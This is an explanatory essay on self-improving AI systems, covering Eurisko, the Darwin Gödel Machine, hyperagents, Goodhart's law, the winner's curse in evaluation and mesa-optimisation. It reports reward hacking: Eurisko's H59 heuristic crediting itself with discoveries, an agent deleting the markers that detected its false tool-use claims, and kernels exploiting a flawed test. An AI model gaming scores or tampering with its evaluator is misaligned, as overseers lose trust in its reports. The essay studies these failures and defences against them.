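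The second tournament is the best evidence that Eurisko had learned something about how to design fleets. Johnson reports that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before it, which would not have been enough time in the first year. Many of the old designs were now illegal, but some of the general heuristics still worked, such as choosing nearly extreme values for a ship's features. Eurisko was transferring what it had learned between two very similar tasks, and Lenat helped it both times.

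### The rule that claimed credit

Eurisko gave its concepts and heuristics a Worth score between 0 and 1,000. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999, and Lenat could not see at first what made it so good. He found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

To see why this works, suppose a heuristic's Worth is the average Worth of the discoveries that carry its name. (Eurisko's actual calculation was more complicated.) A heuristic with ten discoveries worth 400 each has a Worth of 400. If it adds its name to 40 discoveries worth 900 each, its Worth rises to 800, although it has discovered nothing new. This required no intent from any part of the program, because Eurisko produced many heuristics and its scoring favoured one that happened to add its name to discoveries it hadn't made.

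The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko also wrote a heuristic whose rule was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This fault fixed itself, because the heuristic was machine-written too and was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

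### The loop in current systems

Current systems use a language model to write the changes. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and test software. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent modifies its own code to produce a child, which the system tests on coding problems and adds to the archive if it works. The language model's weights stay fixed, so everything the system learns is stored in the code, prompts and tools around the model.

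The archive includes agents that are not the current best, because a mediocre one may lead to a better one later. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar archive and favours parents with high scores and few children. Suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent with a score of 0.30 and five children gets a weight of 0.05. One with a score of 0.20 and one child gets 0.10, so the system is twice as likely to pick it.

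The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the handwritten procedure in its search that uses an agent's test results to select what the agent should improve. This works for coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at making changes to itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting better at writing poetry would not necessarily make an agent better at modifying its code.

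They therefore created hyperagents, which are programs that combine a task agent that solves problems with a meta agent that proposes changes. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself. In one respect, hyperagents are closer to Eurisko than the Darwin Gödel Machine is, because they can change their own rules for making changes.

### Results with hyperagents

On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 over 80 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 0.142 to 0.307 in the same number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements comparable, so there is no sign that an editable meta agent is an advantage in coding.

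They also tested hyperagents on two other problems. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot rewards, it writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

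| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the program improved at judging papers. The starting program scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. If the conferences had accepted half the papers, a program that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval for hyperagents, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the score of the human-designed reviewer.

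The result for robots is clearer. The human-designed reward directly measured the robot's height, and hyperagents scored higher because their rewards usually led the robot to jump instead of standing tall. But hyperagents did not do significantly better than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on either problem. They seem to have done about as well without human customisation, which could save engineers a lot of work on new problems.

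The versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive did significantly worse on both problems. With a fixed meta agent, the median run still scored 0.0 on paper review after 100 rounds, so being able to edit the meta agent helped hyperagents recover from a bad start.

### Did the learned way of improving transfer?

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot experiments and gave them a new problem, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics questions. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it improve the task agent for 50 rounds.

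The transferred hyperagents started at 0.0 and reached 0.630. The original meta agent, working on the original task agent, stayed at 0.0. When the researchers transferred the parts separately, the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620 and the task agent gave a gain of 0.100. The meta agents had acquired tools that help with any problem, such as a record of each version's score and a memory of what earlier changes had done.

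This is good evidence that something useful transferred, but the starting score was again zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so much of the gain could come from being better at noticing and fixing broken output. When the meta agents could also change and the search ran for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. The transferred skills therefore seem to speed up the early rounds more than they raise the final score.

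Starting with a program that already works gives a better test of improvement beyond such repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent a human-designed grader to improve over 200 rounds. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, but the average size of its errors fell only from 0.178 to 0.175.

Other researchers are building benchmarks for this kind of transfer. *RecurSciBench* (2026), for example, measures how experience with various scientific tasks affects an agent's performance on new ones.

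### Changing how a model learns

Hyperagents rewrite the program around a language model but leave the model's weights fixed, which may limit how much they can improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists saturation of the agent framework as a critical negative result for SICA, an earlier coding agent that edits all of its own code. For improvements to compound for longer, AI systems would probably also have to find better ways to train models.

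*AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026) tests this ability. An agent receives ten research projects, each with working code for training a model, and has to produce a better training algorithm. It has four hours to write code and twelve hours to run it, and it never sees the final evaluation. The supplied algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0.

Across 29 configurations of six systems, the average score was 0.166, which is about 7 per cent of the way from the supplied algorithm to the best possible result. The best system scored 0.250, or about 17 per cent of the way. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the other 141 averaged 0.126. These changes may not have caused the whole difference, because the stronger systems may also have been more likely to try them.

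Between the lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8 to 64 per cent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. At the lowest setting, the agents on average made the supplied algorithm slightly worse. *AI4AI-Bench* concludes that today's agents recover a competent standard method but do not design a better one.

These results don't contradict those from hyperagents. Hyperagents had up to 200 rounds of testing and often started from a program that barely worked, whereas the agents in AI4AI-Bench had 16 hours and started from a working method. So far, there is much stronger evidence that agents can improve themselves by repairing and organising their own code than by inventing better learning algorithms.

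### Goodhart's law

In all these systems, the quality of the score limits the quality of the search. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Random error alone is enough to cause the regressional variant. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, the true value of a candidate that scores 10 points above the mean is then only 5 points above the mean, and the other 5 points are luck. Any system that keeps the highest scorers has this problem, even if no program tampers with the scoring.

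In the extremal variant, the score is a good guide to ordinary candidates but fails for unusual ones. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that searched for faster CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics chips. Users found that some of the reported speed-ups weren't real. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check on their results. The test may have worked well enough for ordinary kernels, but the search reached some that measured as fast without being both fast and correct. Traveller's rules also modelled real combat poorly for extreme fleets, as the ships with 101 crew members show.

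The causal variant occurs when an action changes the score without changing whatever normally produces it. For example, a heuristic usually got its name on a good discovery by helping to make it, but H59 added its own name directly. In a similar case from work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers scored agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, so it got a high score without solving the problem.

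In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. The Traveller tournaments are an example from the organisers' point of view, since they presumably wanted realistic battles, while Lenat wanted to win under the rules as written. His fleet was a success by his own standards, because winning was his actual goal rather than a proxy.

A case can belong to more than one variant. If the agent that removed the markers was trying to deceive its evaluators, that case was adversarial as well as causal. The score alone can't show intent, because it would be the same if the agent had found the trick by accident.

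### Protecting the evaluator

The obvious defence, which Lenat used, is to put the scoring code where the program can't change it. In the main experiments, hyperagents likewise can't change how the system evaluates agents or chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues also run the agents' code in isolated containers and keep a record of every change and test result.

However, protecting the scoring formula would not have stopped H59, which changed the list of discoverers that fed into it. The agent that removed the markers likewise changed what the scoring program could detect. An evaluator therefore needs protected inputs as well, such as its own record of which heuristic produced each concept or which tools an agent has used.

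Even fully protecting a test doesn't fix its flaws. The CUDA kernels could have exploited the flaw in the evaluation code without changing the code. Eurisko followed the rules in Traveller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test problems prevents agents from learning the answers but doesn't stop them from gaming the score used during the search.

Testing on hidden problems can reveal some kinds of gaming. Hyperagents improved by 0.200 (from 0.140 to 0.340) on the Polyglot problems used in the search, and by 0.183 on the full benchmark, which consists largely of new problems. Most of the improvement carried over to the full benchmark, so it can't come mainly from tricks that work only on the problems used in the search. But exploiting a flaw in the test program would raise both scores. To find such a flaw, researchers need a second test that doesn't share the first one's code,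 or people to examine the winning programs, as users did with Sakana's kernels.

Protecting parts of the system also limits what it can improve. A hyperagent with fixed parent selection cannot correct a search that wastes time on poor parents. Zhang and colleagues regard the fixed parts as both a safeguard and a limitation, and report preliminary experiments in which the system also improved how it chose parents.

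### Undoing changes that do not help

Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed another defence in the 1990s, the success-story algorithm. A program keeps a change to itself only if it has earned reward faster since that change than it did over any longer period. Let R(t) be the total reward by the current time t, and let the surviving changes have occurred at times v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₖ. The rule requires

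$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

If this isn't true, the program undoes its latest change and checks again.

Suppose a program made one change at step 100, when its total reward was 10, and another at step 200, when the total was 30. At step 300 the total is 45. The program has earned 0.15 per step since it started, 0.175 since the first change and 0.15 since the second. The rate is lower since the second change than since the first, so the program undoes the second and keeps the first. If the total had reached 60, the three rates would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the program would have kept both changes.

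The rule counts the time a program spends on changing and testing itself, so a change that takes too long to find can fail even if it helps. It also gives an early change credit for all the reward that follows, including reward from later changes that it made possible.

But the rule depends on R measuring genuine reward. If R were the sum of the Worth scores in Eurisko, H59 would have made R rise faster, so the rule would have kept H59. The rule can also be wrong about changes that don't game the score. If the world gets easier over time, every change will appear to help. And the rule may remove a change before its benefit appears, such as a high learning rate that looks worse for the first 500 steps.

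The hyperagents experiments don't show whether this rule would work better than an archive. In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced its parent whether or not it was better. The success-story algorithm would have gone back to the earlier agent whenever the rate of reward failed to rise.

### Demanding proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has a much stricter condition for changing itself. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes it as a theoretical system that accepts a change to itself only when it can prove that the change increases its expected utility. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, environment and code, and the utility it should maximise. It searches for proofs while it works, and rewrites itself when it finds a suitable one.

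A proof would rule out changes that did well by luck, but nobody can run a machine that requires one on realistic problems. For a coding agent, the proof would have to cover how a language model with billions of weights behaves on problems that no one has written yet. *Darwin Godel Machine* describes a system that takes its name from the idea but replaces the proof with evidence from experiments. That evidence is noisy. A score of 34 per cent on 50 problems has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

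A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, was designed to be closer to the original idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its measure, clade-level metaproductivity, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance. An agent that scores 0.25 but whose descendants tend to score 0.35 could therefore be a better parent than one that scores 0.30 but whose descendants score around 0.28. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a program with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. Real programs have to estimate it from the descendants they have tested.

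A Gödel machine guarantees only that its changes serve the goal stated in its axioms, so proof would not prevent gaming either if that goal were wrong. If the axioms defined utility as recorded Worth, the machine could prove that adopting H59 was an improvement. If they defined utility as a kernel's measured speed in a flawed test, it could prove that exploiting the flaw was worthwhile.

### When both levels change at once

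Letting a program change both how it solves problems and how it improves itself can also make it unstable, even if its score is accurate. Suppose a program that reviews papers has an acceptance rate 40 percentage points too high. In each round, the part that proposes changes subtracts s times the current error, leaving 1 − s times that error. If s is fixed at 0.5, the error halves every round.

Suppose the proposing part can also change s, and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the last round reduced the size of the error. The table shows the result.

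| Round | Correction factor | Error with changing factor | Error with factor fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.13 | −0.63 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.53 | −0.66 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 2.53 | −46.6 | 0.001 |

The changing factor does better for the first five rounds, and each increase in the factor follows a real improvement. But any factor above 2 overshoots so far that the new error is larger than the old one. From the fifth round on, the factor stays at 2.53 and the error grows by about half each round, until it's larger than at the start.

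A memory file from one hyperagent run records a similar overcorrection. One version accepted 25 per cent of the papers and got 63 per cent of the decisions right. A later version accepted 53 per cent and got 61 per cent right. Two generations after that, the program accepted 94 per cent and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The program's notes attributed the drop to overcorrection, and the next version rejected borderline papers by default. This doesn't show that the editable meta agent caused the swings, since a fixed one could also overcorrect.

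Lenat had similar trouble with Eurisko. He designed it to modify its own control code, but he reports that this always resulted in bugs. In the companion paper, he warns that changes to heuristics are "potentially explosive" and must be rare, and that changes to the language for writing them must be rarer still. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a recent system, MetaSkill-Evolve, that similarly improves its skills in a fast loop and its method for improving them in a slow one.

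Changing the task agent and the meta agent at the same time also makes it hard to tell which change helped. If a new version has a better task agent but a worse meta agent, its score may rise at first, and the harm will appear only in its descendants. Researchers can separate the effects by holding one part fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did in their transfer experiments, though each test requires more runs.

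In the paper-review example, changing the correction factor more slowly would only delay the problem, because the factor would still pass 2 eventually. Going back to the previous factor whenever the error grows would solve it, since a factor of 1.69 still shrinks the error by almost a third each round. This works because the program in the example can't alter its measurement of the error.

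## Choosing the best of many candidates on the same test

Luck alone can inflate the score of the candidate a search selects, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The amount of inflation depends on how many candidates there are, how large the test is and how the candidates differ.

### A hundred equally good candidates

Suppose a search produces 100 classifiers, each of which would label 70 per cent of all possible examples correctly. The search scores them on 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

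$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx0.0145$$

or 1.45 percentage points. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the truth, so the best classifier appears to be about 73.6 per cent accurate. With 10,000 classifiers, the figure is 3.85 standard errors, and the best appears to score about 75.6 per cent. On new examples, both winners would average 70 per cent.

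The inflation depends more on the size of the test than on the number of classifiers. Trying a hundred times as many classifiers adds 2 points. Using ten times as many test examples reduces the inflation for 100 classifiers from 3.6 points to 1.1.

Real candidates rarely make independent errors. They often share training data and much of their design, so they tend to fail on the same examples. An unusually hard test then lowers all their scores together and has no effect on which one wins. Only the examples on which candidates differ can do that. Let q be the share of examples that exactly one of any two candidates gets right, n the number of examples, and κ the expected maximum of as many standard bell-curve draws as there are candidates (2.51 for 100). The expected inflation is then

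$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

Independent classifiers with 70 per cent accuracy differ in this way on 42 per cent of examples, which gives the 3.6 points above. If they differed on only 10.5 per cent, the inflation would be 1.8 points.

Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both effects:

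$$\text{inflation}=\kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here e is the part of the standard error that candidates don't share, and s is the spread of their true accuracies. The table shows the formula's results for 100 classifiers with independent errors and an average accuracy of 70 per cent.

| Spread of true accuracy, in points | Best score, per cent | Winner's true accuracy, per cent | Inflation, in points |
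|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 70.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 1.6 |

A search is therefore most likely to pick a candidate that scored well by luck when the candidates hardly differ. This often happens late in a run, after the search has found the easy improvements.

### Tuning past the best settings

Many searches also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they can move towards settings that suit the quirks of the test. Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured the harm this can do in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each from a known distribution, which let them estimate any classifier's true error very accurately. On each data set they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters by four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts and tests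 a model on each part after training it on the other three.

The average cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further tuning fitted chance features of the sample. In the first example, the winner's curse only made the score misleading, whereas here continued optimisation also made the classifier worse.

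Cawley and Talbot then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. One had a single setting for its sensitivity to differences between examples, and the other had a separate setting for each input feature. The simple version had a significantly lower error on most of the data sets, and the flexible one on only one. With perfect tuning, the flexible version would never do worse, because it can copy the simple one by making all its settings equal. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version did better on the score used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error was 22.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for the simple version.

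Meta-learning often adds adjustable settings intended to improve the fit, but they help only if the outer loop has enough data to choose them.

### Random search in architecture search

Neural architecture search, in which a program designs a network by choosing its operations and connections, became a way to test whether elaborate searches are worth the extra computation. Even when a paper reports that its search found a network better than any human design, the search algorithm may have contributed little. Researchers may have restricted the search to designs that are nearly all good, and the winner may have scored well by chance. Comparing the result with designs sampled at random from the same set, with the same budget, shows how much the algorithm adds.

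Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared random search with leading architecture search methods in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Their main baseline trained one large network that contained every candidate. At each step it picked a candidate at random and updated the weights that candidate used. It then scored random candidates with these shared weights and trained the most promising ones from scratch. On standard language and image benchmarks, random search was competitive with the leading methods.

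Li and Talwalkar also reviewed recent papers from major conferences and found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the methods from search to final evaluation. The papers that released code left out the random seeds, and all but two reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run. They repeated their own experiments with several sets of seeds.

In the same year, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues compared several well-known searches with architectures drawn at random from the same set. On average, the searches did about as well as random sampling. The researchers blamed both the narrow set of designs and the shared weights, which gave poor rankings of the candidates. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, the architecture ranked first using shared weights was actually between 15th and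 19th.

Learned search can still beat random search. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), 20 architectures from a trained search program reliably scored higher than 20 random ones, and the advantage remained after longer training. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also describes random search as less efficient than heuristic search, but notes that researchers now widely use it as a baseline. Researchers have also built benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-101, which lists the results of separately training every architecture in a small search space. They can use these lists to check whether a search found one of the best designs.

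### Why reused test sets have held up

Thousands of researchers have compared models on the same few public test sets, so we would expect published results to be badly inflated. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that reusing test data invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. As a worst case, suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 55 per cent. If the contestant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined answers will score about 69 per cent, but this method would do no better than chance on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015.

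Ordinary research seems to do much less harm. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models made more errors on the new pictures, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the ranking of ImageNet models stayed remarkably consistent. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants see their scores on a public test set but a private one decides the winner. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting in about a hundred competitions.

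Part of the reason is that test sets are large, typically with at least 10,000 examples according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. Horia Mania and colleagues proposed another reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Models that learn from the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so luck raises the best score among a thousand of them much less than it would among a thousand unrelated models. With 10,000 test pictures and 10,000 models that are each 70 per cent accurate, independent errors would inflate the best score by 1.8 points. If any two models differed on only a tenth of the pictures, the inflation would be about 0.9 points.

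*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set. An AI agent first developed a model using validation scores. A second agent then tried to reproduce it from the training data and a short prompt, without seeing the validation data or the first agent's code. Across eight data sets, prompts of 32 tokens (word fragments) largely preserved the model's performance. A language model's training recipe with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8. When Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting, the second agent did not reproduce the false gains, as the explanation predicts.

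The reassuring results come mostly from large tests and fairly similar models. Results on smaller problems are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overtuning in about 40 per cent of tuning runs, meaning that the search chose settings that did worse on new data than ones it had already found.

### Agents that search for machine-learning solutions

AI agents can now write, train and compare many models in a day, so they choose between candidates much faster than human researchers. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. Its main measure was the medal rate, the share of attempts good enough to win a medal. With AIDE, an earlier agent, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off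 and then fell slightly.

They then let agents search as usual but chose the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. Using test scores both during the search and for the final choice raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points. Changing only the final choice produced all of that gain for the two agents with less greedy search methods, and more than 60 per cent of it for the greedy ones. The agents had therefore often found a program that scored better on the test than the one they submitted.

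Part of that gap is a winner's curse, because choosing by test score also picks programs that were lucky on the test. Among the 100 equal classifiers in the first example, choosing this way would appear to gain 3.6 points, although no classifier was better than the others. An agent that judged its programs' true quality perfectly would therefore gain less than the 9 to 13 points.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the decline over long runs by comparing two versions of their system. In one, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden examples, and the final choice was based on a second hidden set. They measured performance as the agent's average percentile rank among human competitors.

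| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden examples | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final program by the score used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than from memorising the validation data. This fits the worked example, because candidates share much of their luck only when they are scored on the same examples rather than on different random splits. But the new procedure also stopped agents from grading themselves, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

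With very small tests, the inflation can be larger than any real improvement. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals were real improvements, so the program had many chances to accept a harmful change that happened to score well.

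Reusing the same questions can also make a loop reject better versions, because a version that won by luck keeps its lucky score and a better one may fail to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though their experiments don't establish how much improvement it prevents. Drawing new questions each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a coding agent searched for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent developed the method on six models, and the researchers checked it on a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the validation error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model can't measure the typical error precisely, but the search clearly fitted the method to the six models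 in ways that did not help with the seventh.

Trying more candidates can even make the choice worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored programs for finding patterns in DNA on both a small test and a fuller benchmark. The programs were produced independently, and none built on another's results. In one of two pools, the top scorer on the small test did worse on the benchmark, on average, as more programs were sampled, because a larger sample was more likely to include one pathological program with the highest small-test score. In the other pool, which had no such program, larger samples gave better winners. Luck alone would not make the winner worse on average, so this is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

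Long searches can still produce real progress. On *AutoResearchExam*, a September 2026 benchmark from the company Bespoke Labs, agents worked on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours and saw only validation scores. Their average results on hidden tests kept improving throughout. Models that submitted more often did not do noticeably better, so extra attempts alone did not explain the gains.

### Remedies and their costs

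Testing the winner on fresh data removes the inflation from its reported score, because the winner was not chosen for its luck on those examples. This uses labelled data that could have gone into training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of their labelled data for the search and the final choice. A small fresh set also gives an imprecise estimate. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Halving that error would take about four times as many questions.

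Test data are no longer fresh once people use the results to choose the next version. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of comparisons, using the old one for validation. Selection can still easily return at the last step, as it did when *FML-bench* (2025) ran each agent three times and reported the run with the best test score. If the runs differed only by luck, this would raise the expected result by about 0.85 standard deviations.

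Nested validation makes better use of scarce data. An outer loop of cross-validation repeatedly sets some data aside for testing and reruns the whole search for settings on the rest. Cawley and Talbot compared this with the common shortcut of choosing settings once on all the data and then cross-validating. The shortcut gave lower error estimates on all 13 data sets, even with only two settings to tune. On breast cancer data, it estimated the error at 26.3 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for nested validation. They note that such biases are often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

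The main drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing 100 settings by five-fold cross-validation takes 500 training runs. Repeating this inside ten outer folds takes 5,000, plus ten more to train the chosen models. An agent that searches for 24 hours would need ten separate searches, one for each outer fold. The result is also an average for the search procedure, so it may differ from the accuracy of the model that a final search produces.

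A leaderboard can instead limit what the search learns from each test. Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether a new model beat their best so far. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. That is few enough for a test set of 5,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence overall, that the test score is within 2.4 points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. Agents with this limited feedback did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. But the run has to stop after 50 submissions or 7 improvements, whichever comes first, and a margin of 4.7 points is too wide to separate many competing models.

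Equal-budget random baselines test whether a search method beats making more attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight agents that always started from scratch and kept the best program. This gave an average percentile rank of 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 when agents could build on earlier programs. Building on earlier programs therefore helped, and helped more in longer runs. A more elaborate search may add little beyond that. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents, a simple agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best tree search.

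Such a baseline can double the computation an experiment needs, and it doesn't correct the winner's inflated score. It also has to try as many candidates as the search does. If a search tries 10,000 equally good classifiers and the baseline tries only 100, the search will appear about 2 points better on the 1,000-example test through luck alone.

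## When the learned procedure pursues a different goal

A large, fresh test set can rule out luck, but it shows only what a system does on tasks like those in the test. Two systems that behave identically on those tasks can still behave differently on others. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered this problem for trained models that themselves search for solutions. Such a model could stay competent on new tasks while pursuing the wrong goal.

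### How training could produce a second goal

The argument starts from the fact that training selects a model by its behaviour, so gradient descent can produce any weights that give good outputs, however the network arrives at them. One maze-solving model might rely on many habits, such as turning left at a dead end, while another might work out several routes through each new maze and take the best.

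Hubinger and colleagues call the second model an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the system's internal structure, whatever its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

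The next step is that a model that searches may score best when the tasks are varied. A toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the reason. Suppose there are N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different solution. The optimisation available for each kind of task is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

P is the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. The model's own search contributes x bits to whatever task it faces, and f(x) is the number of bits training uses to make it search that well. Training has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N kinds of task.

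For example, suppose P is 1,000 and a search that adds 20 bits to each task uses up 600. With 10 kinds of task, a model without a search gets 100 bits for each and a model with one gets 60. With 100 kinds, the model without a search gets 10 and the model with one gets 24. The model with a search does better once there are more than 30 kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this theoretical model makes many questionable assumptions. They add that search is also compact, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. A training method biased towards simple models might therefore favour search even when the tasks are not varied.

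A search needs an objective to rank its candidates. Engineers write the loss function used in training, but nobody writes this inner objective. Training affects the inner objective only through the model's behaviour, so training can rule out a wrong objective only if it leads to worse actions on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

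*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the point with evolution, which in effect selected people for leaving offspring. A taste for sweet food helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes many people overweight. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, but call it only an evocative analogy.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser. The base objective is the criterion it uses to choose between models. If the resulting model is itself an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose between its own outputs is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". When an outer loop trains a recurrent network on many tasks, the outer loop is the base optimiser and the meta-objective is the base objective. Mesa-optimisation means that a model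 comes to search because searching helps with some other task, so a learned optimiser such as VeLO, which engineers trained to optimise, is a different case.

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. One form of this is proxy alignment, in which the mesa-objective is a proxy that happens to accompany the base objective in training, as with the agent that looks for red things.

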